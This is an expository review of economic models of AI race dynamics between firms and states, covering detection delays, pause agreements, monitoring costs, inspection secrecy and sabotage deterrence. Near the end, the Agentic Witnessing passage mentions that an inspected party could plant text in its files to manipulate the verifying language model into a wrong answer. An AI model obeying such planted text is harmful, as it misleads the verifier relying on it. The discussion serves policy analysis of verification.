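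Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They do not discuss sharing profits, but a promise to share is hard to believe for the same two reasons. First, victory changes the balance of power, so penalties that seem heavy today may mean little to a state that has won. Second, the state's intentions may change, either because new leaders take office or because having so much power tempts the current ones.

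Gestures of goodwill do not solve this, even when they require sacrifice. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state would make the same sacrifices, since it has even more to gain from being left alone until it wins. The threat of a damaged reputation is also weak, because a dominant state might no longer need other countries' cooperation, and its voters may not punish it for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

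They see more promise in escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and the owner forfeits it by breaking the agreement. In the example, a winner that had promised half of 60 would need to have more than 30 at stake. Patell and Guest identify three problems:

- If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, the winner can wait for that date and then break its promise.
- AI may make its owner so rich that a deposit large enough to strain a government today becomes trivial.
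- A state with powerful AI might take the deposit back by force.

For the first problem, they suggest using AI chips as the deposit. A state could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely as long as it complied with the agreement. If it didn't, the host country could seize or destroy them. The same threat makes theft harder, because the state would have to capture the chips before the host noticed the violation. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

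They are more hopeful about partial reassurance. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone complete dominance, or that the United States would get there first. If so, even an imperfect promise could prevent a desperate act. The promise might also need to last only until the rival caught up. For prize-sharing, this suggests that states should make the agreement early, while neither knows which of them will be asked to share the prize.

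## How quickly a rival's stop must become visible

A developer that would gladly stop if its rival stopped too needs to know what the rival is doing now, and whether the rival would notice if the developer stopped. A chip count or a capability test can't provide this information. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every other competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

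In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh begin with this exchange and ask what makes such coordination hard. In their model, two firms advance the same technology at the same speed. Each can stop at any time but can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The more advanced firm's technology level determines the size of that risk. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think the model may also fit the United States and China.

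### The point at which a firm should stop

Imagine two firms at the same level, one of which has already stopped. If the other advances a little further, it raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing all of them. It should therefore stop once

*G*(*t*) ≤ λ(*t*)

where *G* is the rate at which its profits would grow if it advanced while its rival stood still, λ is the disaster rate, and *t* is the number of years that both have been advancing. The discount rate drops out because the gain and the loss apply to the same future profits. The stopping point is the earliest *t* at which this condition holds.

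In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a share of a market. A firm's own progress enlarges the market at a rate of 0.3 a year, and a firm with a one-year lead takes 73 per cent of the customers. A firm that moves ahead from a tie therefore raises its profits at a rate of 0.8 a year, with 0.3 from the larger market and 0.5 from its rival's customers. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a continuous rate of 40 per cent a year. The stopping point comes when the disaster rate reaches 0.8, after about 3.5 years.

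If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium takes either firm past this point. The proof works backwards:

1. Suppose that one firm has already stopped and the other reaches the stopping point. Further progress now risks more than it gains, so the second firm stops as well. The same is true if its rival stopped at a lower level, because the model assumes that a weaker rival never makes further progress more valuable in percentage terms.
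2. Suppose instead that both firms reach the stopping point while still racing. If one stops, the other sees this. It is then in the position described in step 1, so it stops too.
3. The firm that stopped first therefore keeps its tied position and faces no further risk. If it had continued, the best it could have hoped for was that its rival stood still, and even then the risk would have outweighed the gain. So it prefers to stop.

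Step 2 depends on monitoring, because a firm whose stop went unnoticed would fall behind a rival that kept racing and would still face the disaster.

Even with perfect monitoring, the firms stop later than they would like, so an agreement to stop earlier would still be worth having. In the example, they would do best together by stopping after one year, when the disaster rate reaches 0.3, equal to the market's growth. Only that growth counts, because neither firm wins customers from the other if both advance. The chance that disaster has struck by then is 22 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading firm always goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never started, which here means 1.9 years and a 44 per cent chance of disaster. In one equilibrium, both firms continue to the 3.5-year limit, where the chance is 78 per cent.

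### When the news arrives late

Next, the paper introduces a detection delay. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random time that averages 1/ω years, so ω = 12 means an average of one month. Until then, the firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

A simpler example shows how much delay the firms can tolerate. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α = 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers it at β = 0.25, and it discounts future profits at *r* = 0.1. The disaster rate is constant at λ = 1, so two firms that raced without end could expect a disaster after a year on average. Since λ is greater than α, the firms are past the stopping point from the beginning, and each would stop if it knew the other had. Measured in years of current profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

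- 1/*r* = 10 if both stop now;
- 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) = 1.18 if both race forever;
- 1/(*r* + λ + β) = 0.74 to a firm that stops while its rival races forever.

(These numbers break a condition stated in the paper, that *r* must exceed α − β, but the values stay finite without it because λ exceeds α.)

A firm that stops first, against a rival that will stop when it finds out, can expect

0.74 + 9.26ω / (ω + 1.35)

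Stopping first is worthwhile if this is more than the 1.18 from racing forever:

| Average detection delay | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.07 |
| 15 years | 1.18 |
| 5 years | 1.94 |
| 1 year | 4.68 |
| 1 month | 9.06 |

If a firm's stop takes more than 15 years on average to become visible to its rival, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there are also equilibria in which both stop. If the average delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

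The 15-year limit is surprisingly long, given that disaster is likely within a year or two. At that delay, the news has only a one-in-16 chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping is still worth the risk because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. The general threshold is ω = *r*α/(λ − α + β), so less patient firms need faster news. If they discounted the future at 100 per cent a year, the limit would fall to 18 months.

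Even if the delay in seeing a rival's stop is short enough that both firms eventually stop, they may still race for a dangerously long time, because each wants the other to stop first. With a one-month delay, the firm that stops second ends up about half a year's profit ahead of the firm that stops first. But each month that both keep racing costs each firm about 0.6 of a year's profit, so neither has much reason to hold out for more than about a month. A shorter delay reduces the advantage of stopping second without changing the monthly cost of racing.

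This reasoning lets Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the stopping point is at most of order 1/ω. When the delay is already short, halving it roughly halves the maximum. In the example, their general formula limits the overshoot to

1/ω + 13.6 / (ω − 18.3)

years, provided that the average delay is below about 20 days. An average delay of one week keeps the expected overshoot below about five months and the chance of disaster below 35 per cent. With a delay of one day, the limits are 15 days and about 4 per cent. The true figures may be much lower, because the formula has to cover every equilibrium. Even so, a verifier that wants to keep the danger small should aim for news within days, although news within years would be enough to make the firms stop in the end.

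Signed daily records of what a rival's chips are doing could in principle reveal a stop that quickly, while capability tests several months apart could not. In the model, however, the signal is conclusive because it arrives only if the rival has really stopped. Real records cannot rule out a run at a hidden site, so a cautious developer might wait for more evidence, lengthening the delay.

### Whether the rival would ever stop

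The argument so far assumes that each firm is certain its rival would stop in response. Fudenberg and Koh relax this assumption by letting each firm assign a probability *p* to its rival being rational, and the remaining probability to its being a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. A government that did not believe in the danger would behave the same way.

There are two ways for rational firms to end the race. They can both stop at an agreed moment without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow when it finds out. How much trust each method needs depends on the speed of monitoring. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, there are three zones:

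| Trust in the rival, *p* | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Low: below about 9% | They never stop |
| Medium: about 9% to 17% | They all stop at once or never stop, because neither will go first |
| High: above about 17% | They may still race forever, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises |

In the high zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (*a*/*b*)², where *a* is the odds of rationality at the zone's lower edge and *b* is the odds the firms actually assign. At *p* = 50 per cent, this limit is about 4 per cent.

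Faster monitoring makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also weakens an agreement to stop at the same time. Each firm is tempted to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops. The temptation is stronger when the news takes months rather than years, because a firm loses less by waiting.

Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is rational. Racing forever is still worth 1.18, and the alternatives are worth:

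| Average delay | Stop at the agreed moment | Race until the rival's stop is visible | Stop first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | Both stop at once, or neither ever stops |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | Neither ever stops |
| 1 month | 1.51 | 1.87 | 1.43 | Two rational firms race forever at most 38% of the time |

The second and third columns assume that a rational rival keeps the agreement. If a stop takes an average of three years to become visible, keeping the agreement is the better choice. If it takes one year, a firm does better by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and stopping first is still too risky, so better monitoring has removed the only way to end the race. The agreement fails once the average delay drops below about 2.3 years, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about seven months. Between those two delays, every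 equilibrium ends in disaster.

At such low trust, the chance that both firms are rational is below 1 per cent, so disaster is almost certain whatever the monitoring. But the harmful range also exists at higher trust. If the disaster rate were 0.6 instead of 1, and each firm gave the other a 37.5 per cent chance of being rational, the same formulas would put the range between about two and 3.2 years. In both examples, monitoring that revealed a rival's stop within weeks would be fast enough to avoid the problem.

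Monitoring cannot completely replace trust. In the main example, rational firms would never stop if *p* were below about 5 per cent, even if each saw the other's actions instantly.

### Firms that can slow down and start again

A laboratory that pauses can usually resume, but *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a stop is permanent. Its proof that firms never pass the stopping point relies on that assumption. Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could either keep a race going beyond that point or support an agreement to stop well before it.

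The September paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, does allow firms to resume. Pacing means keeping to the safety threshold as it advances at speed *g*. It is an equilibrium when the effective disaster rate is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing is an equilibrium when the rate is at most (1 − *g*)α. The limit for racing is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth, at rate (1 − *g*)α, while its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. In the earlier example, where pacing becomes worthwhile at a disaster rate of 2 per cent a year, racing remains an equilibrium up to 4 per cent if α is 0.08 and β is 0.04.

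Between the two limits, a firm cannot bring about restraint just by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead can slow to the safety pace until its rival catches up. If the rival races whatever happens, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If the rival would also adopt the safety pace once it caught up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety. The leader therefore needs to know how its rival will behave after catching up, and it cannot learn this by measuring the current gap.

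Monitoring can also come too late to preserve pacing. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader slightly above the safety threshold waits for safety research to catch up. If safety research is already too far behind when monitoring begins, waiting would mean too much lost growth and too long a period of danger, so both firms race forever.

Abraham and colleagues describe a threat to race permanently once either side breaks away, which can also keep these firms pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for a wide range of profit functions and a disaster rate low enough to make the threat credible, the threat works if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together.

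### The lag before deployment

Fudenberg and Koh work out how much secrecy an agreement to pace can survive, using the version of the model in which new capability stays hidden until deployment. If a rival takes *L* years to notice that a firm has broken the agreement, the firm can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* in that time. If *g* is 0.5, a one-year lag allows a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress. The rival then starts racing too, but it never closes the gap.

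The longest lag at which pacing survives is the one that makes breaking the agreement worth exactly as much as keeping it. With the same profit rates as before, a discount rate of 10 per cent and a constant disaster rate above the safety threshold, the paper's formulas give:

| Disaster rate a year | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None, because firms prefer to race |
| 2.1% | 8 months |
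| 2.5% | 3.5 years |
| 3% | 8 years |
| 4% or more | Any lag |

Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. Firms that face a very high disaster rate have reason to hold back even if they see each other's progress only after a delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before deployment. But this helps only if the rival learns what the evaluator knows, and redactions like Anthropic's could prevent that. An evaluator might still be able to report that a company had broken its agreed pace without revealing how.

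In the model, hidden systems also earn nothing and endanger nobody until they are deployed. In practice, companies use internal AI systems to speed up their research, so a hidden lead could grow faster than the formula predicts, and the tolerable lag would then be shorter. But an internal system can be dangerous before its release, which gives a company some reason not to race in secret.

### Why Tan expects a sprint instead

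In these models, firms that see each other clearly can hold back once the danger is high enough. Tan instead expects an endgame sprint when a firm clearly sees that a rival is close to deployment. Much of the disagreement comes from the models' different assumptions about what a firm can win and how a rival can respond.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a small lead brings a small reward. In its exponential example, a firm that advances for one extra month while its rival stands still raises its profits by about 4 per cent, and both firms keep earning afterwards. In Tan's game, the first deployment ends the contest, so the rival cannot respond by racing harder or stopping. Because the winner gets a prize worth 60 and the loser gets nothing, a lead of a single day can be worth the whole prize.

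The models also treat the alternative to racing differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can stop, which removes the danger, so the disaster rate affects their decision. Tan instead compares leading with following, and the catastrophe term cancels out. He defends this comparison by arguing that the race is already under way and that a rival's acceleration is the default. He therefore expects voluntary pause agreements to fail, because they leave the payoffs unchanged.

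Tan's rival closely resembles the firm that never stops in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If each side were certain it faced such a rival, their model would also predict a race to disaster, however good the monitoring. But if each side is confident enough that the other would stop, a pause can work without changing the payoffs. The record of restraint and leaders' beliefs about the danger may then matter as much as the evidence from chips.

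Fudenberg and Koh's optimism also depends on the danger ending when development stops. They consider a version in which existing systems remain dangerous afterwards. A firm then stops only when

*G*(*t*) ≤ λ′(*t*) / (*r* + λ(*t*))

where λ′ is the speed at which the disaster rate is rising. A high but constant danger gives no reason to stop, because the firm faces it either way. In the market-share example, the right-hand side can never exceed 0.4, while a firm that moves ahead from a tie still gains at a rate of 0.8. The stopping point disappears, and perfect monitoring no longer puts a limit on the race.

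In AI, how quickly a rival's stop must become visible depends largely on how quickly a lead becomes permanent. A rival has time to see an advance and respond if an extra month of progress brings a company just a few more customers. But if that month is enough to build a system that makes the company's lead permanent, a rival that learns of the advance on the day of deployment learns too late to respond.

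## How much monitoring deters a secret advance, and what it costs

Monitoring can deter a secret advance without being certain to reveal it. A country tempted to cheat weighs what it would gain by succeeding against what it would lose if its rival found out in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much monitoring would make cheating not worth the risk, and whether two rivals would be willing to pay for it. Gan's analysis starts after both countries have agreed to stop, when the danger is that one of them secretly continues. Fudenberg and Koh's detection delay, by contrast, concerns how soon a firm learns that its rival has stopped.

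### What cheating is worth

In Gan's example, a leader and a follower six months behind it agree to pause AI development for 36 months while they continue safety research. Each then either keeps the agreement or advances in secret. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control of advanced AI is worth another 4. They split control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are:

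| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advance in secret | Pause, with no response in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Advance | Advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pause | Advance | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5.

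Monitoring helps deter a secret advance because a country that discovers one can restart its own programme. Restarting is worth 1.0 to that country and waiting is worth only 0.6, so the threat to restart is believable. A cheater whose rival finds out in time therefore gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

### The least that deters and the most that both will pay

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings a month while a secret advance is under way. If *m* is 0.1, a finding takes ten months on average. A finding is useful only if it comes within the response window, the time a rival has to answer the advance before it becomes decisive. The chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>.

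Cheating does not pay if its expected value is no higher than the value of keeping the agreement:

3.2e<sup>−*mw*</sup> + 1.0(1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>) ≤ 2.5

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2e<sup>−*mw*</sup> ≤ 1.5, so deterrence requires

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / *w*

With a 12-month window, about 0.032 findings a month is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating. At that rate, a finding takes 31 months on average, and the chance of one within the window is only 32 per cent. A cheater therefore has a 68 per cent chance of an outcome worth 3.2 and a 32 per cent chance of one worth 1.0, which gives an expected value of 2.5, the same as compliance. Compared with complying, a cheater gains 0.7 if the advance succeeds and loses 1.5 if the rival responds in time.

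Each country also has to agree to pay for the monitoring, which costs it 27*m*. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept more than

*m* ≤ 1.5 / 27

or about 0.056 findings a month. Any level between 0.032 and 0.056 therefore satisfies both conditions at the start of the pause.

The lower level of monitoring deters a government only if it judges that cheating isn't worth the risk. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than its rival thought, would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A cautious rival might want to limit that chance to 10 per cent, which under Gan's general formula requires ln(10)/12, or about 0.19 findings a month. That would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. With the most monitoring both countries would accept, a secret advance would still succeed 51 per cent of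 the time. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 70 per cent before they would accept enough to reduce that chance to 10 per cent.

For chips that inspectors know about, random checks of complete records could detect violations much more often than deterrence requires. But a secret programme is more likely to run at a hidden site, where a verifier may have to depend on satellites, informants and chance discoveries.

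### Why time runs out during a pause

The response window shrinks as the pause goes on, even if both countries comply. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader (diffusion). Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. A follower that is six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

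In a simplified version, the gap starts at 100 units. Each month the follower closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap through diffusion and another 3.4 units through its own research. At its initial speed it would close the gap in six months, but it takes 12 because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks.

Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that a country needs four times the capacity to do research twice as fast. A secret programme started after a one-year pause would therefore begin with twice the research speed of one started when the pause began. In the simplified version, it would close the gap in about eight months, or about five if the pause had lasted two years. Gan's full model, in which the follower also speeds up over time, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months.

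A shorter window calls for more monitoring, which uses up more of the gain from cooperation:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries prefer racing to monitoring. Their preference changes at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.9 months and the two limits on monitoring meet. Tracking only the countries' capabilities would not reveal this change, because the gap between them is the same as on the first day.

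If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. After that, a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the pause ends on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after detecting cheating, the window shrinks by two months and cooperation becomes unaffordable after month 10.9.

The window shrinks only because computing capacity keeps growing. At Gan's rate, each country's capacity would grow 16-fold during a two-year pause. If the agreement also froze the stock of chips, the window in this model would stop shrinking. It would also be somewhat longer than 12 months from the start, because a cheater could not add chips while it was catching up. Gan does not propose a freeze, but this result is a strong reason to include chip factories in any long pause. Plan A, a proposal by the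 forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for five years, more than three years beyond the point at which Gan's basic example fails.

Gan suggests making the agreement more valuable. If the follower also had to match the leader's safety research, and this lowered the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, the agreement could last until month 25.5. Inspectors would then have to verify the safety research too, but the agreement would still last longer than before if this added less than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

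Evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing capacity as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither side would pay for that much at Gan's basic cost, though half that cost would be low enough. If the two countries also have equal capabilities, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so cooperation depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if only a 12-month lead is decisive, but it cannot begin if six months is enough.

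### How far to trust the dates

Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the dates depend heavily on them. If the leader expected 60 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 2.9. Gan also assumes that the leader's response window stays fixed at 12 months. If it shrank as the window between equals does, the main example would end at month 12.4.

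The payoffs use much lower risks than Gan's simulation, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a completed 36-month pause has a 2.3 per cent chance. With the simulation's risks, a leader that discovered cheating would rather wait than restart, so it could not deter the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research would have made a race safe enough for the leader's threat to restart to be believable, but the agreement could then hold only until month 10.4.

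Even when monitoring is affordable and sufficient, both countries may still race, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. The calculation therefore shows only that cooperation is possible.

The follower's motive for cheating is also unclear. Its research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same capability. If it cheats from the first day and the leader stays halted for all 36 months, the follower's systems overtake the leader's. But the leader then restarts and, in month 39.6, is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to win a war.

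Gan also assumes that every finding is true. If honest countries set off false alarms at a rate of 0.01 a month, the chance of at least one over 36 months would be 30 per cent. If a government believed a false alarm, it would restart the race without cause.

### What transparency gives away

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, instead study how inspections can make a country less safe. They leave out the budget for inspections, which they consider negligible beside the cost of an arms race.

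Coe and Vaynman argue that the fear of secret cheating, which many theories use to explain why arms control is rare, doesn't explain why a country would refuse to prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. In their model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Sometimes the least monitoring that would deter cheating already reveals too much, and then no agreement is possible. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

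Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

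Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor it. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so monitoring them would have required inspectors. Britain would not admit inspectors because they would have discovered how little war material it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

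The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes limit what inspections reveal. The United States first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

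Gan's example gives a rough idea of how much exposure of secrets an agreement could survive. Suppose that secrets lost through inspections reduce each country's gain from cooperation by 0.3, from 1.5 to 1.2. The highest rate of findings each will accept then falls from 0.056 to 0.044 a month, and the agreement ends around month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the loss is more than about 0.64, the agreement cannot start. This calculation, which combines the two papers' ideas, covers only the harm to the inspected country. The other half of Coe and Vaynman's problem, which it omits, is that the inspecting country may be tempted to use what it learns.

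### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

Large AI data centres, like battleships, take a long time to build, and satellites can spot most undisguised data centres above 10 megawatts. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore suggests that states could more easily agree to limit the number or size of these sites than to limit what the chips inside compute. Computation is more like the interwar aircraft industry, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes the wider dilemma of states that want to restrain military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

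An inspector checking computations would be close to several kinds of secret:

- Model weights are the most valuable, because a rival that copied them would have the finished model.
- Training methods and software would help a rival to build better models of its own.
- Customers' data may include company secrets, medical records or government work.
- The layout of the power supply, cooling and network would show a saboteur where to strike.

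A leak of methods would also make monitoring less effective. In the simplified catch-up example, suppose inspections doubled the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower would then catch up in about eight months instead of 12, and the verifier would need nearly 50% more monitoring to deter it.

The leader has more to lose if its methods leak through inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to threaten a secretive state more than an open one, because outsiders already know much of what an inspector would see in an open society. They also expect military-run sites to be harder to inspect, so a data centre that rented chips to companies and also served an army would be particularly difficult.

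### Inspections that reveal less

The missile-factory sensor worked because it checked only one thing. Researchers have tried to make similarly narrow checks for nuclear warheads, whose radiation reveals details of their design. Cankaya describes CIVET, a system that analysed the radiation with software that both sides had developed and showed inspectors only whether the object passed. TRIS, a similar device, used custom-built hardware. These precedents are encouraging, but checking a radiation reading is far simpler than checking what an AI model did.

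In Cankaya's design for AI, computers in a secure room inside the prover's data centre would repeat a sample of the computations taken from network taps. They would also release little more than a pass. A compromised computer could still send out stolen information by varying exactly when it sent its verdict, or by hiding a signal in the light that carried it. To prevent this, Cankaya proposes that the prover convert the light into an electrical signal and back, then forward it in batches or at random times. The verifier would receive a copy of what the prover forwarded and could check that nobody had changed the verdict.

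A computer could also be rigged to give a wrong answer. Because the room releases a verdict only when all its computers give the same answer, this would block the result, and the verifier would learn one bit (a single yes or no) from the failure. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to allow before they investigate.

If a hidden channel leaked 1,000 bits a second, a spy would need about 250 years to extract a model with a trillion weights of eight bits each. But a spy who already had an encrypted copy of the model would need only the 256-bit key, which would take a quarter of a second to leak. Cankaya thinks data centres could keep hidden signals below roughly 1,000 bits a second much more easily than they could eliminate them. That limit would stop a prover from smuggling out very large files, but the room that handles the prover's secrets needs much stricter protection.

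In a method called Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files and answers a verifier's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A verifier that could ask anything might still learn a great deal, because 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility in a million. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on the questions and how often the verifier could ask them. The side being inspected might also plant text in its files that manipulated the model into giving the wrong answer.

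Some parts of such a system already exist. TrustGuard, a research prototype, puts a small, simple device between an untrusted computer and the outside world and lets results out only after checking them. Its developers tested the design in simulation and built the checking device. But TrustGuard relies on one device that everyone trusts, whereas rival states would need several that check each other. Nobody has yet built the full arrangement for AI and let hostile experts attack it.

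Neither side can be sure what is inside an advanced chip, so building equipment jointly may not avoid the need for so many rival computers. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The chip's layout stayed intact, so the change was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya would therefore ask both sides to trust only simple parts, such as fused glass fibres that split a light signal in two and links that carry light in one direction. Either side could remove one of these parts without warning and take it to a laboratory. Such parts are already on sale, but that does not show that a whole system built around them would survive an attack by a state.

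The secure room could be as small as three racks of computers, which would make it easier to guard than an entire data centre. Governments have long built rooms for handling secrets, but it is still unclear how two rivals would install each other's computers in one, power it or load new software without giving spies a way in. Shielding the rest of the data centre would be a bigger job. Radio signals and power lines could carry more hidden data than other channels, and the best power-line filters are specialist products that workers assemble and test largely by hand. Cankaya also suggests cheap jammers, but engineers still have to show that the hardware works.

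Zero-knowledge proofs could let the prover keep its secrets off the verifier's equipment. But they are slow, and the standard versions for AI reveal the model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its parts. Cankaya mentions one method that also hides the architecture, but that method is for a type of neural network used mainly on images.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a less technical remedy, a neutral inspector that sees everything and reports only whether a country is complying. Both sides would have to believe that the inspector would report cheating and had no spies on its staff, which may be hard after what happened in Iraq.

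None of these methods does much to reduce the risk of sabotage. A pass-or-fail verdict can protect the files in a data centre, but inspectors and guards would still see the building's layout. Satellites already reveal where the largest sites are, so a rival would learn less from inspecting those than from inspecting a small or hidden site. The monitoring equipment could also be a danger. A passive splitter only copies light, but Cankaya's design also includes devices that sit on the cable and clean up the traffic as it passes. A hostile government that controlled one of these devices might be able to interrupt the data centre's work.

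### Using the threat of sabotage to deter

Some strategists see the vulnerability of data centres as a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state will sabotage a rival that seems about to dominate AI. It might begin with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the rival's data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. On this view, visibility deters a state from seeking dominance because its rivals could see the attempt and sabotage it.

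With Gan's payoffs, if carrying out such a threat left a discovered cheater with 0 instead of 1.0, the chance of discovery in time needed to deter cheating would fall from 32 to 22 per cent. The monitoring needed at the start of the pause would fall from 0.032 to about 0.021 findings a month. The threat of sabotage might also deter cheating when a threat to restart the race would not be believable because restarting it would be too dangerous.

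But the threat works only if the saboteur knows when to act. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas AI capabilities grow gradually, and outside estimates of them could be wrong by a year or more. A government might attack too early and start a war over a harmless project, or wait for certainty and attack too late.

An attack might also achieve little. Bombs can destroy chips, but the rival's researchers would still know their methods and could keep copies of the weights elsewhere. If an attack destroyed half of a country's chips and its capacity kept doubling every six months, the country would return to its original capacity in six months. Gan cites a related point from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary.

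An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could lead to nuclear war, so the rival may doubt that anyone would carry it out. In Gan's example, a state that does nothing after discovering a secret advance still gets a payoff of 0.6, so it will choose sabotage only if it expects more than that after allowing for retaliation. A cyberattack is less likely to start a war, but the victim may repair the damage quickly, and if it mistakes the attack for an ordinary fault, it will not learn that cheating is punished.

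The threat of sabotage also makes inspections harder to accept. A state that expects an attack has good reason to bury its data centres, divide them among many sites, keep their locations secret and prevent foreign inspectors from seeing where the power and cooling lines run. Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of his palaces for much the same reason, even though he no longer had an active weapons programme to hide.
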